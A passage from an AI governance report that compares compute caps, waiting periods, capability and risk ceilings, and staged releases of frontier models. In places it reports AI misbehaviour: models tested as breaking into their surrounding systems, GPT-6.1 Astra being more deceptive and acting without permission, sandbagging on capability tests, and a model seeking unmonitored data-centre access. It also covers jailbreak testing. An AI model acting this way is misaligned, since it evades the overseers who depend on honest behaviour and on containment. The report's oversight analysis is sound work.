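Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait per model generation hopelessly inadequate. If AI escapes human control after six more generations, he calculates, the waits will have delayed that by 6 × 14 = 84 days. He means this as a generous estimate, and it is even more generous because it assumes that progress stops during each wait, although researchers can keep working with the previous model. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines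 plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. At that rate, even if Anthropic's researchers gave up all AI help for 14 days, they would lose only about a week of progress.

How much a wait slows research depends on how quickly the models improve. Suppose that the boost researchers get from the newest model doubles every nine months. With a nine-month wait, they would have only half of that boost. If it doubled every three months, they would have an eighth. The same arithmetic gives the share of the boost that they would lose under each proposal:

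| Wait after training | Boost doubles every nine months | Boost doubles every three months |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic) | 3% | 10% |
| 60 days (Amodei's lower figure) | 14% | 37% |
| 90 days (Amodei's upper figure) | 20% | 50% |
| Nine months (AI Futures Project) | 50% | 88% |

These doubling times are invented, and the calculation assumes smooth progress and ignores how a wait would itself slow the doubling. But it shows why a waiting period is attractive to people who disagree about how fast AI will advance. Someone who expects slow progress should expect the rule to be a small burden, and someone who expects a very fast takeoff should expect it to have the most effect when it is most needed. The calculation also shows that 14 days is too short to do much in either case. Anthropic's other measure, a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining its next model, probably slows progress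 more. In the terms used here, that delay is a pause, though it covers only one activity at one company.

To enforce a waiting period, auditors would have to judge whether a model's work counted as AI research, such as helping to design an experiment, or as something else, such as fixing payroll software. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to do this. It would like exceptions for safety research, testing and monitoring, but would drop them if companies abused them. One way to limit abuse is to allow new models in safety research only within the published safety allocation.

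Limits based on dates also leave loopholes. A law would have to cover partly trained versions of a model, or researchers could use them before the waiting period began. Amodei's wait applies only to models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company might prefer a series of upgrades that are each too small to count. And as Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument suggests, better scaffolding or more compute to run an old model can make it more useful without changing its training date.

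### Measured capability

AI Futures Project also considers limiting the models used in research by capability instead of age. A regulator could forbid companies to use models in AI research if they score above a certain level on a general measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one number. A stricter version would stop companies from building such models at all, as Amodei's principle on capability thresholds might.

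A limit based on capability tests tracks the danger more closely than a count of FLOP does, and it accounts for improvements in algorithms. But companies can influence the results, for example by training a model to do badly on the tests, which is known as sandbagging. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could usually catch this by training the model a little more on AI research tasks to see whether hidden skill appears, and by having AIs search the company's research records for signs of deliberate underperformance.

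In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues for a different measure, perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it has not seen. The usual figure is its logarithm, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a lower figure means better prediction. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test set and GPT-4 about 0.91, while the models that brought major advances in mathematics and cybersecurity score below 0.8.

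Developers can't easily fake a good understanding of text, and the measure remains useful after models get every question right on many other tests. But it describes only the pretrained model. As thezvi points out, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, despite nearly three years of progress between them. Most of that progress came from training after pretraining and from teaching models to reason step by step. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

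Scores from different companies are also hard to compare because the companies use different training data and test sets, a weakness Pachocki himself acknowledges, according to Mint's *Explained*. If every company chose its own test set, each could pick one that made its model look weak to stay under a cap. A regulator would need its own secret test set and a way to correct for differences in how models divide text into tokens.

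No one knows which perplexity score is dangerous, either. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* reports that Pachocki expects new abilities to appear between 0.7 and 0.68, but that OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them. He wants developers to agree on shared limits that would be lifted as monitoring improves, but PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he hasn't set a first limit or a date. For now, perplexity looks more useful as a signal for regulators to tighten some other limit than as the limit itself.

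### Estimated risk

All of these quantities are proxies for danger, which AI Futures Project would eventually like to limit directly. Several independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate, for each company, the chance that its operations over a coming period lead to an existential catastrophe, such as an irreversible AI takeover. The government would take a weighted average of the estimates, using the same weights for every company, and forbid any company's average to exceed a ceiling, for which the group gives the example of 1% a month.

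The figure comes from the scenario in which regulation cuts the risk of takeover from 75% to around 40%. At full speed, AI in that scenario needs 18 months to get from automating all coding to outperforming the best human experts at almost every mental task. If n companies each run a risk r every month for T months, and the risks are independent, the combined risk is

1 − (1 − r)^(n × T).

If three companies each carry a 1% monthly risk of a takeover, the chance of getting through one month without one is 0.99³, or about 97.03%. The chance of getting through 17 months is 0.9703^17, or about 60%, so the combined risk over that period is about 40%.

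A ceiling of 1% a month is too high if the cap works as intended, because a cap is supposed to lengthen the 18 months that the full-speed scenario takes. If the cap added a year, making 30 months in all, a 1% ceiling would allow a total of about 60%. Each company would have to stay below about 0.57% a month to keep the total at 40%. The number of companies matters just as much, since six companies at 1% a month would reach 40% in eight and a half months. It would be safer to set a total for the whole industry and period, and then divide it among the companies.

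Even 1% is very high by the standards of other industries. AI Futures Project compares it with US aviation rules, which allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. Spread evenly over a month, 1% is about 14,000 times that hourly risk, and the accident could end human civilisation. The group suggests 1% as a figure that might be achievable while racing China, but doubts that companies would find even that easy to meet. For instance, they would need plans for a training run that produces a more capable model than expected, or for a model caught trying to gain unmonitored access to the company's data centre.

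A ceiling on risk rewards safety measures that the other limits don't take into account. A limit on compute, for example, gives careful and careless companies the same allowance. Under a risk ceiling, a company could comply by choosing a safer design that needs ten times as much compute, or by withdrawing a model that had misbehaved. It could also go faster when it had a strong safety case.

All of this depends on the estimates, and nobody can check them against experience. Suppose the assessors put a company's risk of disaster at 1% a month when it is really 3%. The chance of a year without disaster is 89% at the lower rate and 69% at the higher one, so such a year would be weak evidence that the estimate was right. METR already publishes risk assessments of AI companies, but its frontier risk report gives no numerical estimates.

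Companies would also press the assessors to find their models safe, and AI Futures Project admits that it is difficult to build an institution that can resist this pressure. It also worries that a hostile government could use vague risk estimates to punish a company it dislikes, which would be harder to do with a compute quota that applies equally to everyone. thezvi doubts that anyone can specify the risk reports in Amodei's plan well enough to stop a determined company from gaming them. He accuses Anthropic of having already written one safety framework to satisfy California's law and another that it actually means.

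The assessors' powers also matter. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework under which CAISI, a US government body that tests AI, must evaluate models before release. CAISI can't block a release, and developers may go ahead if it misses a deadline, so the rule depends on CAISI having enough staff to finish on time. A risk ceiling would have the same weakness if companies could continue while waiting for an estimate. Amodei's plan is stronger here because testers could block models. He had proposed that power in June, using aircraft inspection as his example, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*. But if companies must stop when assessors miss a deadline, a shortage of assessors itself becomes a cap.

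### Matching the limit to the shortage

What to limit depends on which capacity is short. If the power grid can't keep up, limiting new chips or data centres makes sense, and the age of the models researchers use is irrelevant. If there are too few auditors, limiting the number of new frontier models would help more than limiting the size of each one. If people can't yet defend themselves against misuse, the cap should restrict access, and a rule that shifts compute towards customers is a mistake.

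A shortage of alignment methods is harder to address, because researchers need both time and strong models to study. Of these proposals, a waiting period combined with a minimum for published safety research seems to fit best. It slows the use of AI to build AI without keeping new models from safety researchers, and it matters more as progress speeds up. But it needs auditors who can recognise AI research, so a government that had to act within weeks would do better to start with the pause or the quotas. A risk ceiling should come last, after assessors have published numerical estimates for a few years and others have had a chance to criticise them.

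| What the cap limits | How to measure it | What it slows | What it leaves free | How companies can get around it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute per training run | FLOP, from chips, speed and time | Larger single runs | Existing models, small experiments, inference | Split runs, copy larger models, improve algorithms or scaffolding |
| Chip production | Chips leaving the factory | Growth of all AI computing | The existing stock | Stockpile, buy abroad, move chips from customers to research |
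| All compute except outside inference (pause) | Audits of what each chip is doing | All training, and the company's own safety research | Sales of existing models | Prepare data in advance, invent customers |
| Compute for capabilities research (70% and 25% minimums) | Audits of compute use and published research | Experiments and training | Sales, safety research, a 5% remainder | Have customers do the research, buy more chips |
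| Capability | Test scores or perplexity | Models above the limit | Anything the test misses | Underperform on purpose, choose a convenient test set |
| New models in AI research (14 days to nine months) | Training dates and records of model use | AI's contribution to its successors | Human research, large training runs, sales | Relabel research, use half-trained versions, make many small upgrades |
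| Estimated risk | Average of independent assessments | Whatever the assessors consider dangerous | Work with a strong safety case | Put pressure on assessors, withhold information |

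## Setting the level of a training-compute cap

Anyone who caps training compute has to pick a number, and most proposals say little about how they chose theirs. The fullest explanation comes from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligence until people can build it safely. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives the reasons for its numbers, which are:

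- Nobody may carry out a training run above 10^24 FLOP.
- Nobody may use more than 10^23 FLOP for post-training, which is further training of a finished model. This covers all new training of models that existed before the treaty.
- Developers must declare runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in advance, get approval from inspectors, and stop if the inspectors tell them to.

In this report's terms, the first two are caps and the third is a threshold. People could keep using existing models of any size, and the treaty's technical body could exempt work such as self-driving cars and medical tools.

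The main cap is strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model somewhat behind the frontier, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. A training run at the limit would cost only about a million dollars. One reader of MIRI's post pointed out that the threshold in the EU's AI Act is ten times higher than the cap, and the threshold in SB 53, California's law on frontier models, is a hundred times higher.

### The reasons for the numbers

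MIRI wants the world to have the most advanced AI that doesn't add substantially to the risk of catastrophe. Setting the cap too low would waste a great deal of value, but setting it too high could be disastrous. MIRI says nobody knows where the danger begins, because nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence, or an AI that can do AI research by itself.

Companies use formulas called scaling laws to predict how a large model will perform, but these formulas alone can't determine where to set a compute cap. They relate training compute to how well a model predicts text, and someone still has to work out what a given score means for the model's real abilities. They also assume that algorithms and data stay the same, but both are improving quickly.

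Given this ignorance, MIRI argues for caution, just as a driver in fog who knows there is a cliff somewhere ahead should brake. To MIRI, the best models of 2025 did not seem dangerous enough to threaten humanity, but they might be close. Companies had begun to say they couldn't rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons. MIRI therefore put the cap below the frontier. Someone who mainly feared job losses might set it lower still, so that no new model would beat the existing ones.

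MIRI expects a treaty to take one or two years to come into force, and by then a run of 10^24 FLOP will produce a better model than it does now, which is a reason to set the cap lower. A higher cap would be easier to monitor, since inspectors notice a run on 100,000 chips far more easily than one on 1,000, but MIRI gave this little weight. The 10^22 FLOP threshold is high enough that hobbyists shouldn't cross it by accident.

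These reasons support a low cap, but they would support 3 × 10^23 or 3 × 10^24 about as well as 10^24. The best evidence for 10^24 is that, as of mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had used more compute than that without a catastrophe. That record doesn't show what later algorithms could do with the same compute. Miotti's draft treaty of 2023 also started at 10^24. MIRI chose the same number two years later, which was in effect a looser cap because algorithms had improved.

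Post-training has a separate limit because those larger models already exist. Developers have published the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of many of them, and no government can recall those copies. A government can still try to prevent large modifications, which need many chips.

### What sixteen chips can do

Alongside its FLOP limits, the draft limits the size of unmonitored clusters. Owners would have to put any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues chose this threshold so that it would be very difficult to reach the training cap on an unmonitored cluster.

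An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, and about twice as many with less precise 8-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit training at 50% utilisation, meaning that the chips reach half their peak speed on average. They call this realistic but optimistic. The cluster's speed is then

16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP per second.

At about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second, a training run would take about two years to reach the cap of 10^24 FLOP and 7.3 days to reach 10^22. With 16-bit numbers and the same utilisation, reaching the cap would take four years.

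A cheat might struggle to keep a training run secret for two years, but one with more chips would need much less time. By the same arithmetic, 100 hidden H100s would reach the cap in about four months, and 1,000 would reach it in 12 days. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to find clusters of 10,000 chips fairly easily, are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and think that finding clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. Enforcing a cap of 10^24 therefore depends on finding clusters of a few hundred chips, which nobody has shown to be possible in a country that wants to hide them.

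### How a fixed cap loosens

If algorithmic progress multiplies efficiency by g each year, a cap of C FLOP permits, after t years, an effective compute of

C × g^t.

Estimates of g vary widely. A common figure is 3, which goes back to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which found that effective compute in pre-training doubles every 8.4 months, a factor of 2.7 a year. The 95% confidence interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, or a factor of about 6.3 down to 1.8 a year.

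In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated that a year of better algorithms raises capability as much as multiplying training compute by about 6. They combined scores from 38 tests into one scale of capability, then compared models built with the same recipe but different amounts of compute to see how much compute alone adds. They credited the rest of frontier models' gains to better algorithms. The estimate of 6 is exp(0.297/0.168), where 0.297 is the yearly rise in capability at constant compute and 0.168 is the rise from multiplying compute by e (about 2.7). They had enough data for only three model families, all versions of Meta's LLaMA. Those families gave estimates of 4, 5 and 20, and the full range of uncertainty was 1 to 50.

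The highest of the three estimates used here comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which uses models from 2023 to 2025 to track the smallest amount of training compute that had reached each of several capability levels. The median fall was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. Results for single levels ranged from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold, and a commenter took that spread as a sign that the method is unreliable. The author replied that he wasn't confident in any particular number, but that even the low results were mostly above 3-fold.

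The table applies these rates to a cap of 10^24 FLOP. If regulators instead lower the cap every year to cancel out the progress, it eventually falls to 10^22 FLOP, which 16 H100s can reach in a week. The last column gives the time this takes.

| Yearly gain (g) | Source | Uncertainty | Effective compute after two years | Effective compute after five years | Falling cap reaches 10^22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
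| 3 | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 1.8 to 6.3 (95% interval) | 9 × 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^26 | After 4.2 years |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues | 1 to 50 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 7.8 × 10^27 | After 2.6 years |
| 16 | MIRI | 2 to 200 (80% interval around the author's own guess of 20) | 2.6 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^30 | After 1.7 years |

Other estimates don't narrow the range much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2 to 6. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post from a research group that tracks AI trends, gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

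DeepSeek-R1 took four times as much compute to train as the 10^24 FLOP cap in MIRI's draft treaty allows. A run at the cap would match R1 after 15 months if g is 3 and after six months if g is 16. If the treaty takes one or two years to come into force, much or all of that fourfold margin could be gone by then, even at the slower rate.

Lowering the cap every year solves this problem only temporarily. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, points out that dangerous training would move to small, unmonitored clusters as it got cheaper. If a single consumer graphics chip were enough for such training, governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible.

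The 10^30 in the bottom row isn't a forecast, though. MIRI's figure of 16 measures how quickly models trained with less compute catch up with those trained with more, and they can do this partly through distillation, which means learning from the stronger models' outputs. Epoch AI notes that distillation doesn't get a developer past the best existing model. The fast rates are therefore more useful for estimating when capped models will reach the present frontier, and the slower rates for estimating progress beyond it.

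### Whether progress would slow

The formula assumes that a cap would not affect g, but there is a good argument that it would. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM, and finds that the transformer's advantage grows with scale. According to Epoch AI's account, the advantage is 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Much of the measured progress may therefore come from applying a few inventions to ever larger runs, and a cap would stop runs from growing.

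*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) attributes a factor of 2,700 of the 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023 to changes that depend on scale. The remaining factor of about 2.6 amounts to 9% a year. If efficiency grew at only that rate under a cap, then after five years 10^24 FLOP would achieve only what about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP achieved at the start.

I would be wrong to build a treaty on that figure.

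The underlying experiments left out post-training and used at most 10^18 FLOP, so the result for large models is an extrapolation over five orders of magnitude. Researchers working under a cap of 10^24 FLOP could still invent a new design that works much better at that scale.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Half of them would have been possible even if developers had been limited to eight H100s, or to the compute that trained GPT-2. Barnett, who also worked on the MIRI draft, concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. However, these innovations may not account for half of the gains, especially if a few innovations matter far more than the rest. Barnett also found that the compute used to develop the more demanding innovations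 doubles every year, so a fixed cap might hold back research more as time passes.

Better data is another source of progress. Epoch AI thinks it explains much of the recent progress, because capabilities rose over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists other ways around a shortage of compute, such as experiments that use less of it and better extrapolation from small experiments. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) cites DeepSeek-V3, which came close to the frontier despite limits on its developer's hardware.

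Progress would probably slow under a cap, but nobody knows by how much. It seems prudent to plan for a g of about 3 and check that the cap would still be tolerable if g were 10.

### Restricting research

Scher and colleagues would try to hold g near 1 by restricting research as well as training. Their draft covers research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, training spread over many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. The technical body would ban some of this research and monitor the rest. Runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list, so that inspectors who found a new method would know that somebody had broken the rules. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted.

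Such limits would also protect against sudden jumps in algorithmic efficiency. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of 7.2, about two years of progress at the usual rate. A cap that falls by a fixed proportion each year doesn't adjust for a jump like that.

Restricting research has serious drawbacks, and Scher and colleagues admit that it is "controversial and normally a bad idea". Governments would interview researchers, track where they work, place auditors in some organisations and punish violations. The top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to manage, but about 70,000 people attend the leading conferences and millions know the basics. A few people with ordinary computers could work on a new approach without anyone noticing. American law already treats certain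 nuclear information as secret from the moment someone thinks of it, but the courts have never settled whether this is constitutional.

A short cap can do without these powers if it starts low enough. Suppose regulators judge that an effective compute of M is safe and want the cap to last T years. They can set it at

M / g^T.

If M is 10^24 and the period is two years, that gives about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP when g is 3 and 2.8 × 10^22 when g is 6. Over five years with g at 6, it gives about 1.3 × 10^20, which 16 H100s could reach in a little over two hours. MIRI envisions a halt that might last decades, and some restriction on research is hard to avoid over that long a period.

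### FLOP as a proxy for danger

Critics object to defining the cap in FLOP. MIRI, citing 2024 work by Hooker and by Heim and Koessler, lists their main objections: compute is only loosely linked to capability, there is no agreed way to count FLOP, and the effect of compute used after pre-training is poorly understood.

Reasoning models have made that last complaint more serious. They work through a problem at length before answering, so they use more compute at inference, where a training cap doesn't apply. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models brought roughly a tenfold gain in training efficiency on some science and mathematics tests. A company under a cap could use its spare chips for longer reasoning.

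MIRI would also prefer to limit capability directly. But developers learn what a model can do only after training it, and by then it may be too late to contain the model. They can estimate a training run's FLOP before it starts, which makes it hard to exceed the cap by accident, and outsiders can check the total by monitoring the chips. Compute should also track capability better if the treaty holds algorithms constant. To address one dispute over counting, the draft uses the number of operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

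*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using compute only as a filter. This works for a threshold, where a mistake means unnecessary paperwork or a missed inspection. A cap has no second stage for correcting mistakes, so it needs exemptions for harmless large models and some other check on dangerous small ones.

None of these replies deals with inference. The 10^23 limit on post-training restricts how far developers can train old models to reason, but nothing in the draft limits how long a permitted model may reason. Scher and colleagues accept that once a model can do serious harm through use alone, governments will have to control inference too, which requires more intrusive monitoring. Their cap makes most sense if it begins before such a model exists, and OpenAI's break-in of July 2026 suggests there may be little time left.

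### Who can change the number

A fixed number goes out of date, so somebody needs the power to change it. Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can amend the 10^25 threshold without a new law to reflect better algorithms or hardware, although the European Parliament or the member states' governments can object. Under California's SB 53, a state department only recommends changes to the law's definitions each year, and the legislature decides whether to adopt them. Both laws impose duties on developers rather than banning training, and a government might hesitate to let officials alter an outright ban so easily.

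In the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body can change the FLOP limits immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the treaty's Executive Council approves it, and the United States and China each have a veto there. Either country could therefore block a cut, and the cap would keep loosening. It would be safer to write a yearly reduction into the treaty and require both countries to agree before skipping one.

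The frequency of reviews also matters. Miotti's draft requires at least one a year. If g is 6, effective compute under the cap grows sixfold between yearly reviews, but by a factor of about 1.6 between quarterly ones. Reviewers would also need a current estimate of g. They could get one from the monitored runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, because inspectors would see how capable a model developers can train with a given amount of compute.

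## Releasing a system in stages

A cap on training compute applies before a model exists. Once a company has trained the model, it can still limit deployment and loosen that limit in steps. A careful staged release has four parts:

1. The developer chooses the first users.
2. It states what people will learn or build while access is narrow.
3. It sets a check before each wider step and says who will judge the result.
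4. It keeps the power to go back.

A staged release is just a slow product launch unless the developer learns from each stage before starting the next. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes the time between stages as time to monitor malicious use and study possible harms. It notes that substantial research of this kind takes weeks, months or sometimes years, so a developer that gives everyone access a few days after the first users can't learn much in between.

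A developer can reverse a release only if it still controls the model. It can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall published weights. Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service and planned to release the weights later, but somebody leaked them after 12 days. A staged release therefore needs good security from the start.

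The developer can limit who uses a system, which functions they can use, or how many units run. If it has too few staff to watch for misuse, it can admit fewer users. If only one function is dangerous, the developer can switch that function off and let everyone use the rest. Limiting the number of units makes sense when each extra unit adds a similar amount of risk, as with driverless taxis.

### GPT-2 in 2019

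OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but released only the smallest of its four versions, with 124 million parameters (individual weights). It released the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full model, with about 1.5 billion parameters, in November. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), the company hoped to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. It had not planned the stages from the start. MIT Technology Review reports that OpenAI adopted the term "staged release" only in May, and that researchers disagreed about whether holding the model back was a sensible precaution or a publicity stunt.

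*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the staged release of GPT-2, explains that the gaps between releases gave the company time to study risks and benefits as the models grew. Four research organisations helped. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, people gave text from the 355-million-parameter model a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the full model. Because the last increase was small, OpenAI was more willing to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could train GPT-2 further to write propaganda, but OpenAI found no strong evidence that anyone was misusing it.

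Detecting GPT-2's output was harder. In August OpenAI estimated that a usable detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. In November its own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which OpenAI considered too low for the detector to work alone, but it still released the model.

The final release therefore depended more on a plan than on meeting a condition. In August, OpenAI had warned that its partners' findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter model could change its mind, but it never specified a result that would stop the release. By then it had also spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version more than five times as large, so waiting longer would have gained little. In November, OpenAI acknowledged that others had released larger models and said it had kept to its schedule to give the field an example of a complete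 staged release.

### Giving defenders a head start

The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 had a more definite purpose, which was to let selected organisations find and repair software flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a model that can find and exploit such flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic kept it from the public and gave it to 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and a public report within 90 days.

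Access then changed quickly:

| Date in 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|
| 7 April | The first partners get Mythos Preview |
| 2 June | Anthropic announces about 150 more organisations, in over 15 countries |
| 9 June | The public gets Fable 5, a restricted version of the new Mythos 5; existing partners get Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Anthropic withdraws both models after a government order |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for some US organisations |
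| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| 21 August | Enterprise customers can use Mythos 5 to scan their own code |
| 6 October | Security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access |

Software maintainers had too little time to repair flaws, and safeguards against public misuse of the model were inadequate. Anthropic based its condition for a general release only on the safeguards, which it wanted to detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to try them first on a less dangerous model.

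Fixing flaws had become harder than finding them. In a progress report of 22 May, again titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read) and reported 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had patched 75, or 14%. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

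Anthropic pointed out that the usual 90-day period for fixing flaws had barely begun, and that it had probably missed some patches. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it wouldn't release. He also denied that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic has a good reason to keep unrepaired flaws secret, but the secrecy makes it hard for anyone else to judge whether the head start is working.

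The condition about safeguards is also hard to assess. On 2 June, Anthropic stated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that no developer it knew of, itself included, had yet built safeguards robust enough for a general release. A week later it declared its safeguards ready and released Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that in less than three months the company had gone from calling the model too disruptive for the public to selling a version of it.

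The evidence for the decision was that outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. But the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one after only brief testing. Anthropic had set no pass mark in advance, and it judged the result itself. It also admitted that it had accepted overly broad safeguards to release Fable 5 as soon as possible. The wider release therefore followed a stated condition, but the condition was loose enough to fit a date the company wanted.

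That condition did not address the other shortage. This matters little as long as the safeguards hold, because the public can't use Fable 5 to attack unrepaired software, but every unpatched flaw is exposed to attack if they fail. A better rule would also have required progress on repairs, such as maintainers having fixed most of the worst flaws in the software that the most people depend on.

Anthropic also chose who got access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying the company for it. In Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), an OpenAI researcher objected to anyone "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, though OpenAI also vets applicants. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* had proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose early users. Such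 a board would also protect auditors, who might otherwise fear losing access if they published unflattering results.

### Withholding functions

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model. When a filter detects that a Fable 5 user is asking about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or trying to copy the model's abilities, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The limit barely affects most users but severely restricts biologists, because Opus 4.8 handles most requests in their field. Anthropic planned a separate programme to give some biologists fuller access.

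In August Anthropic extended access to Claude Mythos 5 by limiting what customers receive. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the danger is greatest when users can steer a model directly. An enterprise customer can therefore have Mythos 5 scan its code and receive a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but can't ask it to write an attack. This design suits a shortage of defenders, since far more people can benefit without Anthropic having to trust each one with the model itself. Direct access remains narrow, and Anthropic offers the model's successor only to vetted organisations, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

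OpenAI made a similar split with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company couldn't rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the level at which its rules require stronger safeguards during development and before release. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the "critical" rating. A model gets this rating if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help.

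OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the model's protections. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests that used jailbreaks to get forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking tasks and tempted them to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving them. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break in in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none. These are OpenAI's own results, and filters that monitor users' conversations are still needed to catch the jailbreak requests Astra doesn't refuse.

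OpenAI's rollout began on 3 September with a limited set of organisations. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6 Astra*, quotes OpenAI's promise to include all paying subscribers "over the coming days". A few days are enough to find faults in the service, but not to study how people misuse it. OpenAI did its safety check before the first stage and announced no further check before the second, so the move to general access depended on a schedule.

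OpenAI planned to release Astra's strongest cyber functions first to a small group of testers, and then to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It did not state what the testers had to show before access widened. It also has a commercial reason to widen access. Fortune (2026) reports that the company considers sales of defensive cybersecurity a critical source of revenue.

Internal tests led OpenAI to cancel its next release, GPT-6.1 Astra, at the end of September. thezvi quotes the company's head of safety systems, who told *The Wall Street Journal* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to push ahead without asking permission. Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, because users would not have liked the model. That makes the cancellation a weaker test of OpenAI's resolve, since it is easier to hold back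 a bad product than a dangerous one that customers want.

### Counting vehicles

Limits on the number of units released are more familiar from automated vehicles. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can exempt vehicles from its safety standards, and a manufacturer may need such an exemption for a car without a steering wheel or pedals. The exemption generally covers at most 2,500 vehicles per manufacturer in any 12-month period and lasts up to two years, and the manufacturer can apply to renew it.

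The SELF DRIVE Act, which the House of Representatives passed in 2017 but the Senate did not, would have raised the limit on exempt vehicles in steps. Each manufacturer would have been allowed 25,000 in the first year, 50,000 in the second, and 100,000 in each of the next two. The four-year total would have been 275,000, compared with 10,000 under the existing limit. The agency would still have judged each application, but the limit would have risen on a fixed schedule, regardless of the vehicles' safety record. A 2026 House bill with the same name would raise the limit to 90,000 a year.

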